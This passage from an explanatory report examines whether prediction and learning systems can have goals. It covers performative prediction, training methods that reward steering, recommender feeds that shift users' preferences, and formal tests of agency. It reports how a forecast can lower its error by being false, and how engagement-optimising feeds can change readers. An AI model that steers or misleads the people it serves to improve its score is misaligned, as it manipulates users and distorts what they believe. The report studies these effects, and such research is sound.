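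To analyse the data, Bottou and colleagues had to assume that what happens on one page doesn't affect the others. They call this the isolation assumption and say it is true only up to a point. A publisher that fills its pages with ads may earn more today but lose users over the following weeks, and the loss won't show up in today's revenue. They therefore recommend also measuring things like how relevant people judge the ads to be. They also worked out how to estimate the change in advertisers' bids after a small change to the scoring, provided advertisers bid in their own interest.

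Their paper begins, "Statistical machine learning technologies in the real world are never without a purpose." Here the purpose is the publisher's, which is consistent with premise 3 of the argument against machine goals. But describing only the click model would leave out most of what determines whether the publisher achieves that purpose.

### Loops in production software

Google engineers found similar problems in many kinds of software. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that live systems that update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour, which makes it hard to predict before release what a model will do.

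In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it will later learn from. If a news site's model gives chess articles a low score, the site stops showing them and collects no clicks that could correct the score. In theory, engineers should use bandit algorithms, which deliberately try uncertain options to learn about them. According to Sculley and colleagues, these algorithms don't necessarily work well with as many options as real products have, so engineers commonly use standard supervised learning instead. They can reduce the problem by making some choices at random or by keeping some of the data free of the model's influence.

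Hidden feedback loops are harder to find because they pass through the outside world. One program on a shopping page might choose the products while another chooses the reviews. Improving either one changes what users click on, which changes the other's data. The programs in a loop can even belong to different companies, so an engineer could read all the code at either company without finding the loop. If two investment firms each use a model to predict share prices, a bug in one model can affect that firm's trades, which move the prices that the other model predicts.

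In *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, Malik (2020) regards this weakness as a drawback of putting prediction first. He writes that models chosen for their predictions are unreliable guides to the underlying system and "sensitive to changes and reactions". Breiman's algorithmic modelling culture openly accepted the unreliability. Its usual test, accuracy on held-out data, can't reveal the sensitivity, because the held-out cases date from before anyone reacted to the new model.

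### Stable and optimal predictors

A bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce predictions that influence the outcomes they are about, which they call performative. In place of a fixed distribution of examples, Perdomo and colleagues use D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with adjustable numbers θ. The model's expected loss on that distribution is its performative risk:

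$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Here Z is an example, with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss function. Because θ appears twice, a model can lower the risk either by fitting the world better or by changing the world into one that is easier to predict.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss of all the candidates on the distribution it produces. Refitting it to the new data would give the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the distribution that it would itself produce.

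For example, suppose that every week a forecaster announces a probability q that petrol will run out. Drivers who hear a high number fill their tanks early, so a shortage then happens with probability p = 0.2 + 0.5q. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2 = 0.2 + 0.1q$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is accurate, and the second is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability.

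| Announced probability | True chance of a shortage | Uncertainty | Penalty for inaccuracy | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.0625 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A forecaster who starts by announcing a 0.9 chance of a shortage will see shortages in 65% of weeks. If she keeps refitting, she will announce 0.65, then 0.525, then about 0.46, and eventually settle at 0.4. This forecast is accurate and stable, with an expected error of 0.24. Announcing 0 would be false, since the true chance would then be 0.2, but it would lower the expected error to 0.20. The announcement calms drivers, which makes shortages rarer and the weeks easier to predict.

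In this case the false forecast at least helps drivers. Exaggeration can also lower the error, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is a 75% chance of heads, which is accurate. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the true chance is then only about 77%. The exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

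### When refitting settles down

Engineers usually respond to changing data by refitting the model. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation and proved that it converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. β limits how quickly the loss function's slope can change, and γ is the function's minimum upward curvature. Each round of refitting multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

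For the petrol forecaster, ε is 0.5, because the chance of a shortage changes by half as much as the announcement. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition holds and the distance must shrink by at least half each time. Here it shrinks by exactly half, from 0.5 to 0.25 and then 0.125.

Now suppose the forecast q is the probability of a traffic jam, and drivers avoid the road when it is high, so the chance of a jam is 1 − q. Then ε is 1 and the condition fails. A forecast of 0.9 leads to jams on 10% of days, so the refitted forecast is 0.1, which brings the drivers back and makes the next forecast 0.9 again. A forecast of 0.5 would be accurate, but a forecaster who starts anywhere else will never reach it by refitting. Sometimes no stable forecast exists. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise,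 so refitting alternates between 1 and 0.

Even when refitting converges, the stable model may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss can change with the outcome. In the petrol example, this bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4. The bound therefore guarantees that the two models are close only when the model's influence is weak.

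In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise that stable models can be far from optimal. They found conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point, and developed algorithms that minimise this risk directly. The forecaster's error of 0.2 + 0.1q is convex, so a successful search would end at the false forecast of 0.

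The original condition is hard to apply to neural networks because their loss is generally not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead makes the distribution depend on the network's predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, reports that refitting can reach stability for neural networks too, and describes a variant that prevents large jumps between successive models. An engineer may also not know that the model is changing the data, a problem that *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses.

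The difference between refitting and minimising performative risk matters for the question of goals. When the petrol forecaster refits, she takes last week's drivers as given and ends with an accurate forecast. If someone instead tries many forecasts, waits for the results and keeps the one with the lowest error, they will end up with a forecast of 0. Both methods use the same squared error, but the second rewards steering because it scores each forecast on a world that forecast has already changed. Perdomo and colleagues note that one can recast any performative prediction problem as reinforcement learning, though they think this hides much of its structure.

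### Which learners steer

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead a learner to steer. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed if it would. Changing the training method can therefore reveal an incentive that was already present.

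They built two very simple tests. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for A, B will be exactly 0 at the next step. Apart from this effect, the best prediction for each number is 0. Suppose each number has a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both then gives a total expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 at every step. Predicting just over 0.5 for A raises the expected error on A to about 1.25 but removes the error on B from the next step onwards, so the total falls to about 1.25. A program passes the test if it keeps predicting 0.

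The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next reward by 1. A program that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which was supposed to make the program maximize only its current reward and therefore defect.

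Programs trained by ordinary methods passed both tests, and neither learned to give up anything now for a later benefit. The program in the first test learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the predictions to reduce the current error. The program in the second used REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes a learning program's settings by training many copies in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes some of their settings. The programs often failed both tests when the population was large, and more frequent replacement also led to more failures. In the prediction test, a copy that happened to predict more than 0.5 for A made B easier to predict and so scored better, and the method copied it. Selection between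 copies therefore favoured steering, even though no single step of gradient descent did.

Further experiments on the prisoner's dilemma separated two causes of cooperation. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, the program cooperated only if this layer added up rewards over more than one step, so the longer time horizon explains that result. They also tried Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, 10% random moves and no outer selection. The program persistently cooperated in three of five runs, about 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, its rewards came mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which gave 0, and defecting after defecting, which gave −0.5. It therefore rated cooperation about as highly as defection, even though the training gave no weight to future rewards.

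Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee a short-sighted learner. A remedy called context swapping worked better. It moves the programs between separate copies of the test, so that one program's investment benefits whichever program comes next. This reduced steering almost to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although with small populations and very short intervals the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

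Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the site more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. The recommender was a small network trained to predict which article a reader would click on. With population-based training it became accurate sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping didn't help here.

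The simulation shows that two training methods with the same measure of success can differ in how much they exploit their influence on readers. The researchers built that influence into the simulation, so it can't show that real readers change in this way.

### Feeds that change their readers

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that put agents at the centre of AI, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that this already happens on social media. Many feeds aim to maximise clicks, and Russell argued that changing people to make their clicks more predictable can achieve this better than learning what they like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a feed might push its users towards extremes. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains his wider argument that nobody can write down a reward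 function that includes everything people care about, with the right weights.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. A feed shows a reader one political article a week. She clicks on a moderate article with probability 0.30, however many she has seen. She clicks on the first partisan article with probability 0.20, but each one she sees raises the probability for the next by 0.05, up to 0.60. Over ten weeks, showing her only moderate articles brings 3 expected clicks, and showing her only partisan ones brings 4.2. A feed that maximises immediate clicks will therefore show her moderate articles every week, while one that maximises clicks over ten weeks will show her partisan ones, even if nobody programmed it to radicalise her.

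Companies have increasingly moved from the first kind of feed to the second. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, write that recommenders used to focus on users' current desires, but that optimising long-term engagement, typically by reinforcement learning, is a growing trend. They cite work by YouTube and Meta, among others.

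Carroll and colleagues wanted to predict, before a recommender was deployed, how it would change its users. They trained a network on records of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to estimate how preferences would develop under a different recommender. They tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove the users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so even a recommender that ignores the future can push users in one direction.

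They judged these changes against the preferences users would develop if the recommender picked items at random, which stood in for preferences formed without its influence. They then asked how much people with those preferences would enjoy what the recommender had led users to choose. By their measure, the reinforcement learning system was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a system they had penalised for shifting preferences. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

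Field experiments have since measured some of this effect, mostly on political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes in an election campaign?*, switched a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. This is evidence against a large short-term effect, but weaker evidence about the feeds' effects over previous years, because turning off an algorithm may not reverse changes it has already caused.

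In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a video site they built to resemble YouTube, giving nearly 9,000 participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Here too, even strongly slanted recommendations had limited effects on participants' policy views, though exposure was brief.

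Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, as reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Seeing more or fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes changed how warmly people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the feeds were reordered for only a short time.

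In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya report an experiment that randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people use X more and become more conservative on some political questions, but switching away from it had no comparable opposite effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after switching it off. This may also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found so little.

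The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change what people later choose to see, which is an essential part of Russell's claim. It is weaker support for his prediction about extremes, because neither switch significantly changed hostility between the parties. It also doesn't show why the feed changed those choices. An algorithm could promote conservative posts because they get clicks today, and change its users only as a side effect, like the short-sighted recommender in the simulation.

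A platform could test the rest of the claim by randomly giving some users a feed trained for immediate clicks and others a feed trained for engagement over several months. If Russell is right, users of the long-term feed should change more, and their clicks should become easier to predict.

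## Tests for whether a system is an agent

An experiment could show whether a feed steers its readers, but people might still disagree about whether the feed is an agent, because they use the word in different senses. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces complaints about the term back to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that no definition was generally accepted. In their weak sense of the word, an agent works on its own, deals with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative. In their strong sense, it also has things like beliefs, intentions and obligations.

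Other researchers have proposed more exact tests. Some need only a record of what a system did, while others need experiments on it. The tests give different answers even on whether a thermostat is an agent.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, proposed a very permissive test in his 1979 essay *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

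McCarthy's example was a thermostat. We can say that it believes the room is too cold, too hot or fine, and that its goal is for the room to be fine. He knew that nobody needs these words to understand a thermostat. But a theory of belief may be simpler if it includes trivial cases, just as arithmetic is simpler with 0 and 1, although nobody needs numbers to keep track of a single object.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's only test for whether a system has beliefs and goals is whether we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. In this approach, which he called the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can also predict behaviour from the physical stance, using the laws of physics and what the system is made of, or from the design stance, assuming that it will work as its designers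 intended. The physical stance is hopeless in practice for a good chess program, but anyone who knows the game can use the intentional stance to predict that the program will usually move its queen away when a pawn attacks it.

Dennett's test requires only that someone try to predict a system's behaviour, and its result is a judgement rather than a number. This report has so far used a similar definition of "goal-directed": behaviour best predicted by the outcome it brings about.

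### Programs and agents

By the mid-1990s, people called many kinds of software agents. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) collects definitions of this sort, including one on which agents differ from subroutines because they persist and have agendas of their own. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to draw the line properly in their 1996 paper *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* An autonomous agent, they proposed, meets all of these conditions:

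- It is part of an environment.
- It senses that environment and acts on it.
- It does this over time.
- It pursues its own agenda.
- Its actions affect what it senses later.

A payroll program takes in data and prints payslips, but Franklin and Graesser didn't count it as an agent because the payslips don't normally affect its next input and it stops after each run. For the same reasons, they ruled out a spell checker that someone starts by hand, but they thought one that corrected mistakes as the user typed might qualify. They counted the thermostat as an extremely simple agent.

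This definition gives a yes-or-no answer that depends on how a program is connected to the world. The Go network of 2014 fails while it predicts moves from a database and passes once someone connects it to a board. The vaguest condition is "its own agenda". If a thermostat passes, then an agenda can be a system's own even when a person chose it, since a householder sets the thermostat's temperature.

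### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into the comparison of agent and device explanations that Langosco and colleagues later adapted to define goal misgeneralisation. A device is described directly as a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Every system can have both kinds of description, so the formula weighs one against the other:

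$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here M_g is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over a list of possible goals, and M_d is the probability if it is a device, averaged over a list of possible devices. The formula treats agents and devices as equally likely at the start. Ideally, each device gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so a complicated device starts with very little weight.

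Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was directly in front of them. In the results below, a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device (−ln probability) | Agent (−ln probability) | Probability of an agent |
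| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | over 0.999 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The triangle that took almost twice as long as necessary still counted as an agent, because a simple rule could not easily have led it to its balloon. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The agent explanation with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation's 64.5 (lower is better). When the researchers allowed the goal to change on the way, the agent explanation scored 30.3. Whether the triangle counts as an agent therefore depends on which goals and devices are on the lists.

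Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat can be described about equally well either way, because "heat when it's cold" is about as short as "keep the room at the set temperature". AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves without any search, is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal is to win at Go, while describing it as a device takes a huge list of weights.

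### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This test depends on what a system would do in other circumstances. A test that looks only at what a system actually does might mistake a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe for something with the goal of stopping the water. Under the paper's definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

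Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of some ice it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, the two numbers change places. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the ice, will start to choose left.

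To apply the test, an experimenter needs a list of variables and the ability to change how each one responds to the others. The system must also be able to find out about each change. The method produces a diagram that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, the outcomes those decisions aim at. It separates ends from means by cutting connections between variables. For example, if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means.

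Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior to a change in how its actions affect the world. A thermostat alone fails this test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues consider the training process an agent but generally not the finished policy, because the policy doesn't change after training.

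The method provably finds the right diagram if agents always choose optimally and can learn about every change. It makes mistakes when other assumptions fail, such as treating a person and a robot helper as a single agent when they have the same utility.

The recommender example in *Discovering Agents* shows why the experiments matter. In 2021 Tom Everitt, who also worked on that paper, and other colleagues had suggested training a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of its user, instead of actual clicks, to remove the recommender's incentive to change people. But if engineers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and therefore the recommendations, so the recommender still adapts to its own influence.

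### Scores for goal-directedness

The same causal structure can be drawn with or without the special variables that Kenton and colleagues use to represent changes, and only one of the two drawings contains an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raised this objection and proposed a score that avoids it. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it is trying to bring about that outcome. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness:

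$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{D} \left( \ln \pi'(D \mid \text{inputs}) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|} \right)$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the candidate goal, D is a decision and |D| is the number of options. Each π′ is a prediction of the system's behaviour that assumes some level of success at U and is otherwise as random as possible. The score measures how much the best of these predictions improves on guessing.

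Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each side a probability of 0.5 yields ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, since its choices depend on the cheese just as strongly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

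If no action can affect an outcome, the score for that outcome is 0. The score also falls when a task gets easier, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. In a grid world with a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares long.

Calculating the score requires a proposed goal, or a set of outcomes that the goal might involve, and a way to try out policies in the environment. The choice of outcomes matters a great deal, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little.

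A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result possible with these abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

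In one test, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can by choosing two blocks from a set of up to five. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers separately test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only task, and use the result to calculate how tall its towers should be. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm and its towers average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

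Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Those models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The method also takes the goal from the instructions, so it can't find goals that nobody asked for.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) controls for skill by changing a task in ways that leave it equally hard. The agent handled these changes, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also checked whether they could read information about the goal from the model's internal activity, which may help distinguish goals that would produce the same behaviour.

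### Six systems compared

The table applies the tests to six systems. The first row covers McCarthy's and Dennett's tests. The rows below cover, in order, the tests by Franklin and Graesser, Orseau et al., Kenton et al., MacDermott et al., and Everitt et al. Except for the recommender, each system is considered without its training or design process.

| Test | Regression line | Frozen spam filter | Thermostat | Recommender retrained on clicks | Frozen game-playing policy | Language model completing text |
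| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it help to talk about beliefs and goals? | No | No | Barely | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Does it act over time on an agenda and affect what it senses later? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Is a goal a better explanation than a direct rule? | No | No | About equal | Probably | Yes | Depends on the goals considered |
| Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | No | No | No | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
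| Does some outcome predict its choices? | Yes, accuracy | Yes, accuracy | Yes, temperature | Yes, clicks | Yes, winning | Only if the outcome is more than the text itself |
| How much of its ability does it use? | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Only if its skills can be tested separately | Only if it has a task |

In the fifth row, a spam filter that classifies 80% of emails correctly scores 0.19 for accuracy, the same as the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. This is because the formula covers single decisions as well as sequences, and the filter's output helps determine whether a classification is correct. Franklin and Graesser would exclude the filter because its classifications don't affect the next email. Someone who thinks of agency as steering events over time will prefer their answer. The score can give the same answer if we choose an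 outcome the filter can't affect, such as the content of tomorrow's inbox.

The thermostat and the game-playing policy both do well on tests of how predictable they are in their usual surroundings, but usually fail tests that change what their actions do. A chess policy trained under the ordinary rules will keep trying to give checkmate even if the rules change so that checkmate loses. A person who learns about the new rule will usually play differently, although, as Dennett could reply, people also keep some habits after they stop being useful.

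Even a regression line can pass the fourth test if we include the program that fits it. Kenton and colleagues analyse a reinforcement learning system with an actor and a critic, and classify the critic as a separate agent. The critic's output is a prediction of reward, and its utility is minus the squared error. By the same reasoning, a line and a program that adjusts it to reduce a measured error form an agent that aims at accuracy. Many people will find this too generous, but it shows that including training in the system can turn an example of applied statistics into an agent.

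A language model is a hard case because its outputs affect its later inputs, but only through its own text. It produces one word, or part of a word, at a time, and each is added to its next input. If it continues a story about a detective, we can predict the text by asking what the detective wants, but it's less clear that the model wants the same thing.

### A key without a lock

In the corridor example, the trained policy goes left to fetch the key before it goes right to the door. The door is one step to the right of the start, so if someone removes the lock, fetching the key only wastes time. A frozen policy whose only inputs are the agent's position and whether it has the key will still fetch it. If Q-learning continues with α = 1 and occasional random moves, a single random step to the right raises the estimate for that action to 1, compared with 0.53 for going left, and the agent then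 stops fetching the key.

By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the policy counts as an agent only when taken together with its training, not when frozen. Comparing agents with devices doesn't settle whether the frozen policy is an agent, because in this one corridor the rule "left without the key, right with it" is about as short as any description of a goal. A policy that also found keys in many different mazes would be harder to explain with a short rule.

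The two scores can be computed exactly if the agent has at most seven moves. For a policy that always reaches its goal here, the MEG score is −ln of the fraction of random move sequences that would also reach it. With the lock, only 1 of the 128 possible sequences reaches the goal, so the score is −ln(1/128) = 4.85. Without the lock, 93 of them reach the door, so the score falls to 0.32. The last row uses the formula from Everitt and colleagues, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

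| | With the lock | No lock, frozen policy | No lock, retrained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route | key, then door | key, then door | straight to the door |
| MEG for reaching the door | 4.85 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MEG for reaching the door with the key | 4.85 | 4.85 | 0.01 |
| Use of ability | 1 | −0.39 | 1 |

While the lock is there, the two goals fit equally well. Once it is gone, the frozen policy's behaviour fits "get the key, then go to the door" much better than "get to the door". Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in agents they trained to open chests, which kept collecting useless keys. The negative number in the last row means the frozen policy now does worse than random moves, which earn 0.66 on average, compared with the policy's 0.53. A critic could fairly object that the policy's input doesn't show whether there is a lock, so it may do badly because it lacks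 that information rather than because it pursues the door only weakly.

Whether to include training in the analysis depends on what we want to predict. The owner of a robot with fixed software needs to know that it will still fetch the key, but a company that retrains its recommender every night has to predict what the recommender and its training will do together. Kenton and colleagues think the analysis should often include the process that creates a system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Some of these processes depend on a person more than others. A person has to notice when a thermostat needs a new design and then work one out, whereas the learning program in the corridor corrects the policy even if nobody knows that the lock has gone.

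### Frames of reference

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. One example is a mouse in a maze without cheese, where wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. This isn't a serious problem for the MEG score, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence. Behaviour in such a maze provides no evidence, so the score is always 0.

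The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Its behaviour in one maze fits all three goals, and every new maze that rules one out still leaves room for further distinctions. Experiments like removing the lock can narrow the choice, but the experimenter has to think of the alternatives first.

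Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which is a full set of choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal, and they argue that each condition requires such a choice. For example, a boundary can go around a thermostat alone or include its heater. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could count as having the goal of 20°, unless we add a rule to exclude trivial goals. They don't define frames mathematically or prove the claim.

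The corridor example supports them, since the answer changed when we moved the boundary to include training. But some answers are still better than others. Once we have fixed the boundary and the candidate goals, whether the policy will fetch the key is a matter of fact. Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on the frame of reference, but people who agree to measure it relative to the ground can still get it wrong.

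### Does being a function count against agency?

None of these tests excludes a system because it is a function. MacDermott et al. and Everitt et al. apply their formulas to policies, which are functions from inputs to probabilities of actions. Even Rajcic and Søgaard, who call language models functions "with bells and whistles", base their doubts on the difficulty of defining goals, a problem they also find with mice.

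In Orseau and colleagues' terms, "it is only a function" is a device explanation. Every system has one, so pointing it out doesn't show that the system isn't an agent. The sceptic has to show that the device explanation explains the behaviour better than any goal does. It does for the triangle that runs in circles and for the spam filter. AlphaGo's network is also a function, but a goal explains its behaviour better.

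The test by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to supporting the sceptic, because frozen functions usually fail it. They fail because they don't adapt, but a frozen function can adapt if the relevant change is among its inputs. Suppose we train the corridor policy both with and without a lock, and let it see whether the lock is there. Its table doubles from 10 situations to 20, and we then freeze it. When someone removes the lock, the policy goes straight to the door, although no entry in the table has changed. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt when told that their actions will have different effects, but what people are told is also an input.

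Abel and colleagues make a similar point about policies in general. A frozen policy that responds to its situation adapts all the time if any change in its output counts as adapting, but never adapts if only a change in the rule itself counts. A sceptic can choose the stricter standard, but it may exclude people too, since we could describe a person as following one fixed and enormously complicated rule whose input is everything that has ever happened to them.

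Dennett argued that a system can have goals even if a mechanical description of it is complete. He imagined Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics alone, without thinking about beliefs or desires. They could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phoned in an order for shares, but they would miss that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, someone could correctly calculate every move of a backgammon program from its weights without noticing that the moves tend to win.

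## Language models and the return of the argument

Engineers can write down the first stage of building a language model in one line, and the line looks like ordinary statistics. They collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then fit a neural network that takes in the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. The loss is

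$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where x_t is the token that actually came next and θ stands for the network's weights. Suppose the text runs "the capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25. That token adds −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 to the sum. If an adjustment to the weights raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.69.

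Researchers call this stage pre-training. It is empirical risk minimisation, with the text so far as x and the next token as y, so the argument that a fitted function cannot have goals applies to language models as much as to spam filters. This time the argument reached a wide audience, because language models could hold a conversation and call themselves "I".

### Statistics, parrots and goals

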